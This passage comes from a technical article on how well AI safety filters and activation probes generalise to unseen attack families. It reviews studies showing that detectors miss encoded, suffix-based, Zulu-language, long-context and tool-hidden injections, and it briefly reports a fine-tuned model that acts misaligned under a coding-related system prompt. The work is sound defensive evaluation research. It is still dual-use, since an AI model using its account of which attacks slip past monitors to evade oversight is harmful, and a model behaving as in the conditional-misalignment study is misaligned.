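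Two of these results are especially relevant to filters. On CivilComments, the dataset of toxic online comments, fine-tuned language models usually reached their best ID and OOD scores at different epochs, with OOD measured by worst-group accuracy. The trade-off nearly vanished when the researchers froze the language model and trained only a linear classifier on top. On a set of yearbook portraits, ID and OOD accuracy rose together for most models, but a small trade-off appeared among the most accurate ones, where competing entries on a mature leaderboard would be.

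Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common inverse correlations are. They expect these correlations to be more common under larger shifts, because more of the features that worked in training become misleading. They also doubt that more training data alone would help, since a larger sample from a biased source has the same bias.

### How wrong labels can reverse the line

Mislabelled training data, or label noise, can turn a rising line into a falling one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trace this to label noise combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. A model cannot fit a wrong label using the features that determine the right one, so if training continues until it fits every label, it has to memorise the wrong ones through nuisance features. This may do little harm on familiar data, but a shift that changes the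 nuisance features can change many of the model's answers.

They tested this on Colored MNIST by training networks to tell digits below five from the rest, where colour could serve as a shortcut. They flipped some of the training labels and trained each network until it made no errors on the training data. When they flipped few labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together across networks. When they flipped many, networks with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

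A second experiment used a version of FMoW in which the region of the world was a shortcut for what the satellite image showed. The researchers trained more than 400 networks and compared three conditions:

- With label noise at a probability of 0.5, and networks that fitted every training label, ID and OOD accuracy were inversely correlated.
- With clean labels, and networks that fitted every training label, the correlation was positive.
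- With the same label noise, but networks that did not fit every label because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size, the correlation was positive but weaker than with clean labels.

The shortcut alone was therefore not enough to reverse the line, and neither was label noise that the networks had not fully memorised.

Sanyal and colleagues also prove a bound for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and label an input positive if the total is above zero. Suppose the classifier uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. The shift moves only the nuisance features. Its average direction lowers the classifier's total by an amount that grows with γ, and σ measures its randomness. If C is the largest total the classifier gives to any input, and C is less than τγk, the shift flips the label of a positive input with a probability of at least

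1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / 2σ²M²)

With τ and γ at 0.5, M and σ at 1, and C at 5, for example, the bound is 43% for 50 nuisance features and 86% for 100. In simulations with one useful feature among 300, memorising more wrong labels made a classifier use more nuisance features and give them more weight. Enlarging a training set with noisy labels therefore raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, whereas with clean labels both rose. The negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy weakened and then became positive as the direction of the shift moved from directly opposing the classifier's weights towards being unrelated to them.

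*HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed benchmark errors and found wrong labels in safety datasets. But the satellite experiment used far more label noise than a careful developer would tolerate, and a filter fine-tuned for a few epochs may never memorise its wrong labels. The risk is greatest for a developer who scrapes a large set of attacks, labels them automatically and trains until the filter fits every label.

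### Benchmarks on which shortcuts still work

If shortcuts can reverse the line, the many rising lines in published benchmarks might suggest that models rarely depend on shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that most of these benchmarks do not test for shortcuts. They call such a benchmark misspecified. (Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" for something else: a training objective that conflicts with OOD accuracy.)

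A benchmark tests reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut becomes harmful on the new data. For this to happen, the correlation between the shortcut and the label must reverse or weaken enough relative to noise, according to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers.

The two-clue filter shows why. Suppose format points to the right label on 90% of new inputs. OOD accuracy is then (85 + 5w)%, so the filter that relies only on format scores highest on both tests, with 95% on familiar inputs and 90% on new ones. The line rises even though the best filter ignores wording. It falls only when format is right on fewer than 85% of new inputs, because format is then less accurate than wording.

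Stanford HAI's account of this research, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), gives a medical example. A model trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. X-rays from a second hospital would not reveal the problem if its patients with collapsed lungs also had chest tubes. A useful test would need X-rays of untreated patients. Similarly, a second archive of ordinary company emails would not reveal that a filter treats anything formatted like an email as harmless.

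Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets their conditions for exposing shortcuts. A strong line is therefore evidence that the test does not expose shortcuts. A missing line is weaker evidence that it does, because Gaussian noise or a shift too severe for any model can also make the line disappear.

Researchers who audited leading OOD datasets found that most still show accuracy on the line, so few pass the audit. Stanford HAI reports that the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and that the researchers also found harmful shortcuts in CivilComments. Other studies suggest which datasets test reliance on shortcuts more strongly. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) contrasts Colored MNIST, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and Waterbirds, where simple shortcuts shift strongly, with the subtler shifts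 typical of DomainBed. Teney and colleagues found an inverse correlation on datasets including Waterbirds, which swaps the backgrounds behind land birds and water birds between training and test. Miller and colleagues found no line on Camelyon17, though that alone does not prove that a shortcut was responsible.

For future benchmarks, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the relationship between shortcut and label, and preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This advice is useful for testing whether a filter relies on shortcuts, but less so for estimating how often it will be right next month, because ordinary traffic may keep most of the old correlations. A benchmark chosen for its reversals would make the filter's everyday performance look worse than it is.

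### OODSelect: finding reversals inside a rising line

A benchmark can show a rising line overall and still contain examples on which the better models do worse. Olawale Salaudeen and another group of colleagues built a method, OODSelect, to search for them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, describe these steps:

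1. Train many models on the familiar data, varying architecture, pretraining and settings. The number ranged from 710 to 4,200 per dataset.
2. Measure each model's ID accuracy and apply the probit transform.
3. Record which models get each new example right.
4. Choose a subset size S, and search for the S new examples that give the lowest correlation between the models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the subset.
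5. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

correlation + λ × (S − sum of weights)²

The second term keeps the size of the subset close to S.

In Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, the correlation across models was 0.89 on all 6,122 images from a new camera location but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 (about 16%). For models detecting whether chest X-rays showed any abnormality, a plot in the paper shows a correlation of 0.86 on the full data from a new hospital system and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images (77%). The paper's full list of results shows −0.46 for a subset of that size and −0.83 for one of 50,000.

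The next table uses the full list. Each row except Terra Incognita shows the largest subset with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or below, the cut-off that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues recommend. The table gives rank correlations alongside Pearson correlations, which measure how close the points are to a straight line.

| Dataset | All new examples | Pearson, all | Rank, all | Subset | Pearson, subset | Rank, subset |
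|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| VLCS, photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
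| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The reversal is large for chest X-rays and CivilComments. In PACS, it covers only about 6% of the images and disappears in the rank correlation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged, but their results support this more for some datasets than for others. On hospital 5, the rank correlation in the subset is positive. In Terra Incognita, it is −0.22 with a standard error of 0.18, which is hard to distinguish from zero, but it reaches −0.54 in a subset of 1,500. The rank correlations matter more for leaderboards, which are used mainly to rank models.

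The Camelyon17 rows also differ greatly from the results of Miller and colleagues, who found no clear trend. The two studies used different collections of models. Part of the explanation may be that including some very weak models can make the Pearson correlation high even if the good models are in no particular order. On hospital 5, the rank correlation over the whole test set is only 0.48.

### Does OODSelect only find what it searches for?

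One objection is that a search through thousands of examples for a negative correlation is bound to find one. With two models, it nearly always will. Suppose filter X gets 800 of 1,000 prompts right and filter Y gets 700, including 200 that only X gets right and 100 that only Y gets right. Removing 101 of the prompts that only X gets right puts Y ahead by 700 to 699 on the remaining 899, about 90% of the test, without telling us anything new about either filter.

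With hundreds of models, the better ones have to do worse on a subset of examples in general, which is less likely to happen by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues test for this by splitting the models. They use 60% to choose the examples, 20% to choose among versions of the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the correlations they report. If the search had exploited quirks of particular models, the negative correlation should have vanished in the last group.

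But models across the three groups are often closely related, such as two sizes of the same network, so the researchers repeated the test with different architecture families for selection and testing. The strength of the correlation changed, but they report that their conclusions held. Their example is the chest X-ray dataset, which had the strongest reversals.

They also compared OODSelect with two simpler ways of choosing examples. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, at 0.89 for 1,000 Terra Incognita images and 0.84 for 55,000 chest X-rays. This rules out subset size as the cause of the reversals, but random selection involves no search, so this comparison alone does not answer the objection. The second method chose the examples that the most models got wrong. Its correlations were mostly near zero. The correlation was −0.24 for 1,000 Terra Incognita images and reached −0.44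 for 7,500 chest X-rays. Difficulty alone therefore does not explain the large reversals.

Wrong labels in the test data are harder to rule out. When there are only two possible answers, a model is marked right on a mislabelled example only if it misjudges it, so better models will score lower on these examples. The comparison with the most often misclassified examples catches only part of this problem, because weak models may be marked right on many mislabelled examples, which keeps those examples out of the comparison.

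What the selected examples have in common is not fully known. In Terra Incognita, they include partly hidden animals and infrared photographs, while many of the excluded images show animals in the centre of the frame in daylight. Among the chest X-rays, a category of lung-lining conditions called "Pleural Other" makes up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full data. This difference is statistically significant but much too small to tell a doctor which patients are affected. Subsets of different sizes overlap more than expected by chance, but when the researchers used language and vision models to describe the subsets in words, the results were inconsistent.

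The study tests held-out models on the same images that the search selected, so the correlations do not show that the pattern would appear in new images. To test that, someone would have to describe the subset, collect new examples that fit the description and see whether the better models did worse on those too.

The reversals also depend on what the models were trained on. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models that had not been trained specifically on the familiar data, and found positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, on the selected examples. They warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been equally new to these models, or equally familiar from public training data. On a safety leaderboard, a subset that reverses the ranking of filters fine-tuned on one collection of attacks may therefore not reverse the ranking of general-purpose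 models judging the same prompts.

The results on held-out models make it unlikely that the search found the larger reversals by chance, but there is weaker evidence that shortcuts cause them. In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues claim that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of mixing different kinds of examples. They changed this to "can be" in the conference version, which their results support better.

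### What a leaderboard may infer from a strong correlation

Suppose that, across the filters on a leaderboard, accuracy on familiar data has a correlation of 0.95 with average accuracy on new attacks. The leaderboard's maintainers can infer that, for similar filters and a similar mix of attacks, ranking by either measure gives roughly the same order. They should still check the rank correlation among the leading entries, because a few very weak filters can produce a high overall correlation even when the order at the top is close to random.

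The filters may rely on shortcuts despite the correlation, since shortcuts may still work on most of the new attacks. The filters' order may also change for some types of attack, as the invented filters A, B and C illustrate. If Family 4 makes up 10% of new attacks and the other three families 30% each, A catches 79% of new attacks, B 72% and C 58%. The order is the same as on familiar data, and the correlation between the two sets of rates is 0.99. On Family 4 alone, the correlation is about −0.5. Three filters are too few for a reliable correlation, but even with more filters, the overall correlation would still hide the reversal if Family 4 remained a small part of the average. An operator can find such a reversal only by plotting the families separately.

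## Scoring on attack families the safeguard has never seen

When testers can train a filter themselves, they can get a held-out-family score through leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO), which treats each dataset as a family:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the filter on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Start again with the next dataset, until each has served as the test once.

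For K datasets D₁ to D_K, the score on dataset i is

LODOᵢ = metric(filter trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

and the simplest headline number is the mean of the K scores. The metric can be accuracy, AUC or the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. DomainBed used the same design for images. LODO scores a training recipe rather than a finished filter, because each round produces a different filter, and a developer would normally release yet another one, trained on all the data.

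### Near-perfect familiar scores and lower held-out scores

Fomin ran LODO on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two datasets contain attempts to extract the same password, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 rounds. The filters were linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a language model's activations at the end of the user's message, using learned weights.

For comparison, Fomin used five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing.

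| Model whose activations the probe reads | Cross-validated AUC | LODO AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The probes' cross-validated scores differ by at most 0.003, but their leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) scores differ by up to 0.091. The probe on the smallest Qwen model scores slightly higher than the Llama probe in cross-validation but 0.083 lower on held-out datasets. Ranking these probes by cross-validated score would therefore not have predicted their order on held-out data. The results fit the vertical-line pattern that Teney and colleagues describe, in which models perform almost equally well on familiar data but differ widely on unfamiliar data.

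The LODO scores may even be a little too high. Fomin compared layers of each model by their LODO accuracy, which is a form of oracle selection because it uses results on the held-out data to choose a setting. On Llama, accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% depending on the layer and token position.

Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could also compare familiar and held-out accuracy on each one, using the Llama probe:

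| Dataset | Contents | Familiar | Held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | Harmless company emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Prompt injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
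| safeguard | Manipulated contexts and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, and deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so its small gap is uncertain. The four large gaps are well beyond sampling error. The Enron row shows that false alarms can also increase on new data, since a probe trained without Enron emails flagged 17.4% of them as attacks.

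Detection on the same held-out dataset also varied widely between models. InjecAgent contains attacks hidden in the output of tools that an AI agent uses. With this dataset held out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, detection was 28.7% at one layer and 64.8% at another.

### Why the gap is hard to close

A probe can use a dataset's identity as a shortcut only if it can be identified from the activations. To check this, Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time on raw activations and 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Guessing would be right about 5.6% of the time.

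This shows that the shortcut is available, but not that the probes use it. Fomin therefore measured how much each feature's weight shrank when one dataset was missing from training, and called a feature a shortcut if its weight fell to half or less in the worst case. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma. But deleting the 14 Llama features changed the average AUC on held-out datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for them. Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

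Fomin also tried seven remedies, six on Llama and the last one in this table on Gemma:

| Remedy | Change in LODO accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the filter so that a second network cannot tell which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / size of its dataset | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / √(size of its dataset) | −0.5 |
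| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Delete the shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of these remedies comes close to closing gaps of 17 to 25 points, though Fomin did not tune them exhaustively. The second remedy, removing the directions that identify datasets, raised detection by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify datasets must also carry information about harm.

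All seven remedies rework the same training data. Adding new kinds of data can help much more, as Akhi (2026) shows in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*. Akhi trained a small language model to detect prompt injections, leaving attacks in encodings such as base64 and attacks split into pieces out of the training data. Accuracy on a test of those attacks and harmless prompts was 66.7%, and rose to 96.5% after Akhi added 24 examples of the missing attacks to the training data. Neither a larger model nor more data of the old kinds had a comparable effect.

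Adding the 24 examples made the filter much worse at classifying harmless encoded requests, which a test on attacks alone would have missed. On 50 harmless requests that Akhi wrote in new encodings, the filter's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 9.3% because it had learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack.

### Pooled scores and one-sided datasets

Fomin's LODO AUC has a weakness as a headline metric because it pools scores from separately trained probes, one for each held-out dataset, and these probes may use different parts of the scale. Suppose one probe gives harmless prompts 0.1 and attacks 0.3, while another gives harmless prompts 0.5 and attacks 0.9. Each probe has an AUC of 1 on its own dataset, but pooling their scores in equal numbers gives an AUC of 0.75, because the second probe's harmless prompts score above the first probe's attacks.

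This problem affects Fomin's probes, whose best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. Some probes also ranked prompts badly within a single dataset. Among the six datasets that contain both classes, AUC ranged from 0.994 on the safeguard dataset to 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of attacks hidden in emails, code and tables. The pooled figure doesn't separate the loss caused by different score scales across datasets from the loss caused by poor ranking within them.

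The two faults need different repairs. If only the scale of the scores has shifted, a new threshold may be enough, but a filter that ranks attacks below harmless prompts needs retraining. A shift in scale still lets attacks through, because a service has to choose its threshold before the new attacks arrive.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, show how much the threshold can matter. They set the threshold of MTK, a jailbreak detector that reads a model's activations, to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions. The same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the underlying model. When they reset it on real users' prompts for Llama-2, the false-positive rate fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, but the mean detection rate across twelve jailbreak families also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0%.

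Calculating a separate AUC for each family would avoid pooling, but it can still hide a failure at the threshold in use. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 on a family that adds an adversarial suffix to each request, yet it caught 0.2% of those attacks. Most of them scored above most harmless prompts but just below the threshold. A better summary for a leaderboard would be the average of the families' detection rates at a threshold fixed in advance on separate harmless traffic.

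A second weakness is that 11 of Fomin's 17 datasets hold only one class. Six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. On the attack-only datasets, accuracy is the same as the detection rate, which rewards a filter for flagging everything. One detector Fomin tested, made by the company deepset, came close to doing that. It caught at least 96.6% of the attacks in every category tested, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. It would have ranked near the top of a leaderboard that only averaged detection rates over attack families.

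One-sided datasets also make shortcuts easier to learn, as with the Enron emails, but they are not the only source of the gap. On the five two-class datasets other than BIPIA, accuracy was on average 12.5 points lower under LODO than under cross-validation. With BIPIA included, where 95.3% of prompts are attacks, the drop was 41.1 points.

The remedy is to pair attacks with harmless prompts that look like them. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a filter tested largely in Russian, matches each harmful prompt in its development sets with a harmless one from the same domain, such as the history of fascism. For a separate set that contains only injections, it reports detection alone.

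### What probes learn instead of harmfulness

Fomin's results don't show which cues the probes rely on. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, investigated this with probes trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but on two new sets of harmful requests, they caught 0.0% to 30.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of AdvBench.

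A badly placed threshold does not fully explain this. At the same threshold, one probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10.2% of the harmless prompts in Dolly but none of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues carried out several experiments:

- They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short sequences of words. On familiar data it was usually more than 95% accurate, so a filter can pass the familiar test without any understanding of harm.
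- They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in a dataset and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original dataset still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions.
- They had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions of two datasets to remove the typical phrasing. The probes then classified between 82.7% and 100% correctly.
- They tested harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged between 40% and 80%.

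Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn typical phrasings and trigger words. The second and fourth experiments support this most directly. The recovery in the third experiment is harder to interpret, because a probe that labels any text in an unfamiliar style as harmless would also have done well. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would distinguish between the two explanations.

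Language models seem able to recognise harm, so the cause is probably something else. When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether a request was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset tried. They may have seen these public datasets in training, but the gap between their accuracy and that of the probes is still large.

Limited variety in the training data probably explains part of the collapse. Fomin and Wang et al. both tested probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B with AdvBench held out. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 other datasets, caught 90.8% of the AdvBench requests. The two probes from Wang et al., each trained on two datasets, caught 15.2% and 41.7%. On HarmBench, Fomin's probe caught 42.8%, and the other two caught 7.5% and 29.0%. The studies differ in other ways, but the probe trained on more datasets did better on both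 benchmarks, even though it missed more than half of the HarmBench requests.

### Production probes and alignment training

Commercial developers also test their safeguards on held-out conditions. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on both, as well as on very long prompts and published jailbreaks, which were absent from training. The first four result columns give the share of attacks missed.

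| Probe | Short prompts | Several turns | Long prompts | Jailbreaks | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| The probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
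| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 82.1% |

The long prompts hide a familiar kind of harmful request in computer code. The linear probe fails because it averages over every token, so a 90-token request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens makes up only 0.01% of the average. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so the surrounding code cannot dilute the request. Adding long prompts to the training data also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

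MultiMax caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82.1% of the harmless long ones, which is another reason to include harmless prompts in held-out families. Good results on one new condition also did not guarantee good results on another. The attention probe missed only 2.4% of jailbreaks but 87.9% of attacks in long prompts, and its training had included neither.

Several papers from late 2026 report similar limits. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that probes could pass the standard test by tracking how far an AI agent was into its conversation and how much text it had just read. Training on harmless inputs matched to the attacks removed most of this shortcut in applications seen during training. In new applications, this training still reduced false alarms, but how well the probes detected attacks depended on the model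 and the threshold. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists transfer to other deployed systems as an open question.

Safeguards that consist of training rather than a filter also need held-out tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses AI systems to develop fixes for failures such as power seeking and hallucination. It tests each fix on a held-out benchmark with the same kind of failure in a new scenario, domain or format. The benchmark for power seeking is a set of text-based games, and the one for prompt injection moves the attack into a setting where the model uses tools.

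With alignment training, the dangerous inputs may be ones that resemble old training data rather than new ones. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it misbehaved substantially on two of eight questions when given a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code training. Outside testers unaware of the model's history would have had no reason to include such a prompt.

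### What counts as a family

Fomin treats each dataset as a family, but testers can also divide the data by type of attack, language, format or date. The choice can change the score by tens of points.

Fomin compared two of these definitions: leaving out one dataset and leaving out a whole category of attack. Accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% when one dataset was left out to 44.6% when the whole category was. The category consists of AdvBench and HarmBench, which are similar, so the probe can still learn from one when only the other is left out. For jailbreaks and hidden injections, accuracy changed by one point or less.

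Holding out a larger family is therefore not always a harder test. Detection on a set of email attacks rose by 9.9 points when the other hidden injections were also left out of training. Sources within one category can also differ greatly, and an average for "harmful requests" hides the 48-point difference between AdvBench and HarmBench.

Akhi compared a random train-test split with a split by attack type. The filter classified 100% of test prompts correctly under the random split and 75.5% under the split by attack type. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt, so the filter may have recognised templates. Under the split by attack type, the filter caught 88.1% of the attacks broken into pieces but only 18.2% of the encoded ones, although both types were new to it.

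Holding out whole attack families does not always lower the score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a filter called AdvGuard against attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the attacks on average and raised no false alarms. However, all four families pursue the same goal, and the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as those in training. A filter that had learned to recognise that pool and flag everything else could get the same result.

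The data can also be divided by language. Tehabsim and colleagues tested twelve jailbreak families, including Zulu. They looked for families that a detector ranked well (an AUC of at least 0.85) but rarely caught (less than 20% at the 5% operating point). Excluding the suffix attack, 9 of the 16 combinations of detector and model had such a family, and in 8 of those 9 it was Zulu.

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) divide the data by interface, the form in which a filter receives its input: a single prompt, a conversation, a log of an agent's actions, or a text with a policy to apply. They rewrote 1,000 cases in several of these forms and trained a small filter on them. On three benchmarks with unseen interfaces, its F1 averaged 45 points higher than the starting filter's. On ordinary prompts and replies, it was 0.35 points lower. A leaderboard restricted to prompts and replies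 would have shown almost no difference between the two filters.

Pham and colleagues also use "unseen" loosely. Their training data included logs of agents' actions, and one of their three benchmarks consists of such logs. They count its interface as unseen because the logs have a different format. This is a reasonable test, but an easier one than testing on an interface with no counterpart in the training data.

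A more objective rule is to use the date a prompt was written. A prompt written after a filter's release cannot have been in that version's training data, but it may still follow an old template, so the type of attack may not be new.

A family can also be new by any of these definitions and still share the training data's shortcuts, like the benchmarks that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call misspecified. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested how well held-out question-answering datasets reveal a model's robustness to shortcuts already documented in existing models. Some datasets revealed it less well than a simple test on familiar data. Štefánik and colleagues attribute this partly to shortcuts that the training and test datasets share.

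These choices can change a ranking, as the invented filters show. Averaged over the four new families, A catches 70% of attacks, B 70% and C 57%. A and B tie, despite their very different results on Family 4. If Families 1 to 3 are the same type of attack from three sources, and the leaderboard counts them as one family, the means become 55% for A, 67% for B and 56% for C. A then falls from a tie for first place to last.

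Testing more prompts per family would not settle whether A or B ranks higher. If the four families were a random sample of future attacks, the standard error of the mean would be about 15 points for A and 3 for B, even with unlimited prompts in each family. Only testing more families would reduce this error. Real leaderboards do not sample families at random, so the uncertainty may be greater. Operators should therefore fix their definition of a family before seeing any results, and publish each family's score along with the mean.

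### Failure under shift or a different task

A low score on a new attack family may mean only that the filter's developers never meant it to catch that kind of input. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) compare their own filter with ProtectAI v2, a widely used prompt-injection detector. ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a 50-item benchmark that they had generated with a language model, but 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JBB-Behaviors. They interpret the drop as evidence that the detector had memorised public attacks and could not generalise to new ones.

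But the harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests for harmful content, which contain no injected instruction to detect. In Fomin's tests, the same detector likewise caught 0.0% of direct harmful requests, although it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and 100% of attempts to extract a password. It also did well on new attacks of the kind it was built for. On Akhi's synthetic injections, it classified 93.6% of prompts correctly, the best result of any detector tested, and caught all 300 encoded attacks. Those injections date from well after the detector's release, so memorisation does not explain the result.

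ProtectAI v2 still does poorly on some attack families within its task, catching only 8.0% of the hidden injections in Fomin's collection and 36.7% of 60 injections people wrote for deepset's public test. These results are evidence of failure under shift, whereas the JBB-Behaviors result mostly reflects a mismatch between the benchmark and the detector's task.

The F1 of 0.000 is also doubtful. Neves and colleagues present it as the best value over all thresholds, but a threshold low enough to flag all 200 prompts would give an F1 of 0.667, since half of them are harmful. The figure probably comes from the detector's default threshold. Their own filter scored 0.714, only slightly better than flagging everything.

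*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* requires each held-out benchmark to test the same failure mechanism as the training benchmark, so that a poor result cannot simply mean that the fix addresses something else. Leaderboard operators could likewise ask developers to state in advance what each filter is for, and include only families within that purpose in the held-out mean. Results on other families would still be useful to a buyer who needs one filter for everything, but they belong in a separate column on coverage. If a filter cannot accept an input, the cell should stay empty instead of counting as zero. Fomin leaves cells empty for two products that cannot represent an agent's tools.

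### Products that outsiders cannot retrain

LODO requires retraining the filter for every dataset. Leaderboard operators cannot do this with a commercial product that they can only send prompts to, and they usually do not know which public datasets the developer trained on.

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) worked under similar restrictions in *CorrectGuard*, treating three filters with public weights as if they were closed and running them on 13 public datasets. Average accuracy, with each dataset counted equally, was 58%, 68% and 69%, and the filters missed 46% to 59% of harmful inputs.

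The study applied LODO only to a second model, which predicts whether a filter's verdict is right. It did not retrain the filters, and any of them might have seen some of the 13 datasets in training, so their accuracies are not held-out-family scores. If they had seen some of the data, they would probably do even worse on new attacks.

For closed products, the practical solution is to write new attack families after the version under test is released. Each family needs harmless prompts in the same style as its attacks, and a variety of writers and templates. The operator also has to keep the family secret or replace it after use, because a published family can end up in the next version's training data. Newly written prompts can give very different results from published ones, as they did for Qwen3Guard-8B.

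Testers cannot tell why a closed product does well, even on a newly written attack family. The developer may have trained privately on similar attacks, in which case a high score reflects good coverage of that kind of attack and is weak evidence of how the product will handle the next one. A buyer may not mind, since the product catches the attacks either way. But a leaderboard meant to measure generalisation needs many different families, so that no developer is likely to have covered them all.

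Evaluators should also rerun the old attack families whenever a product changes, because a change meant to catch one attack can weaken detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 1,600 reference prompts that MTK uses for comparison with examples of the suffix attack. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but mean detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the change did not improve detection of the suffix attack, and mean detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

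## Scoring by the worst group

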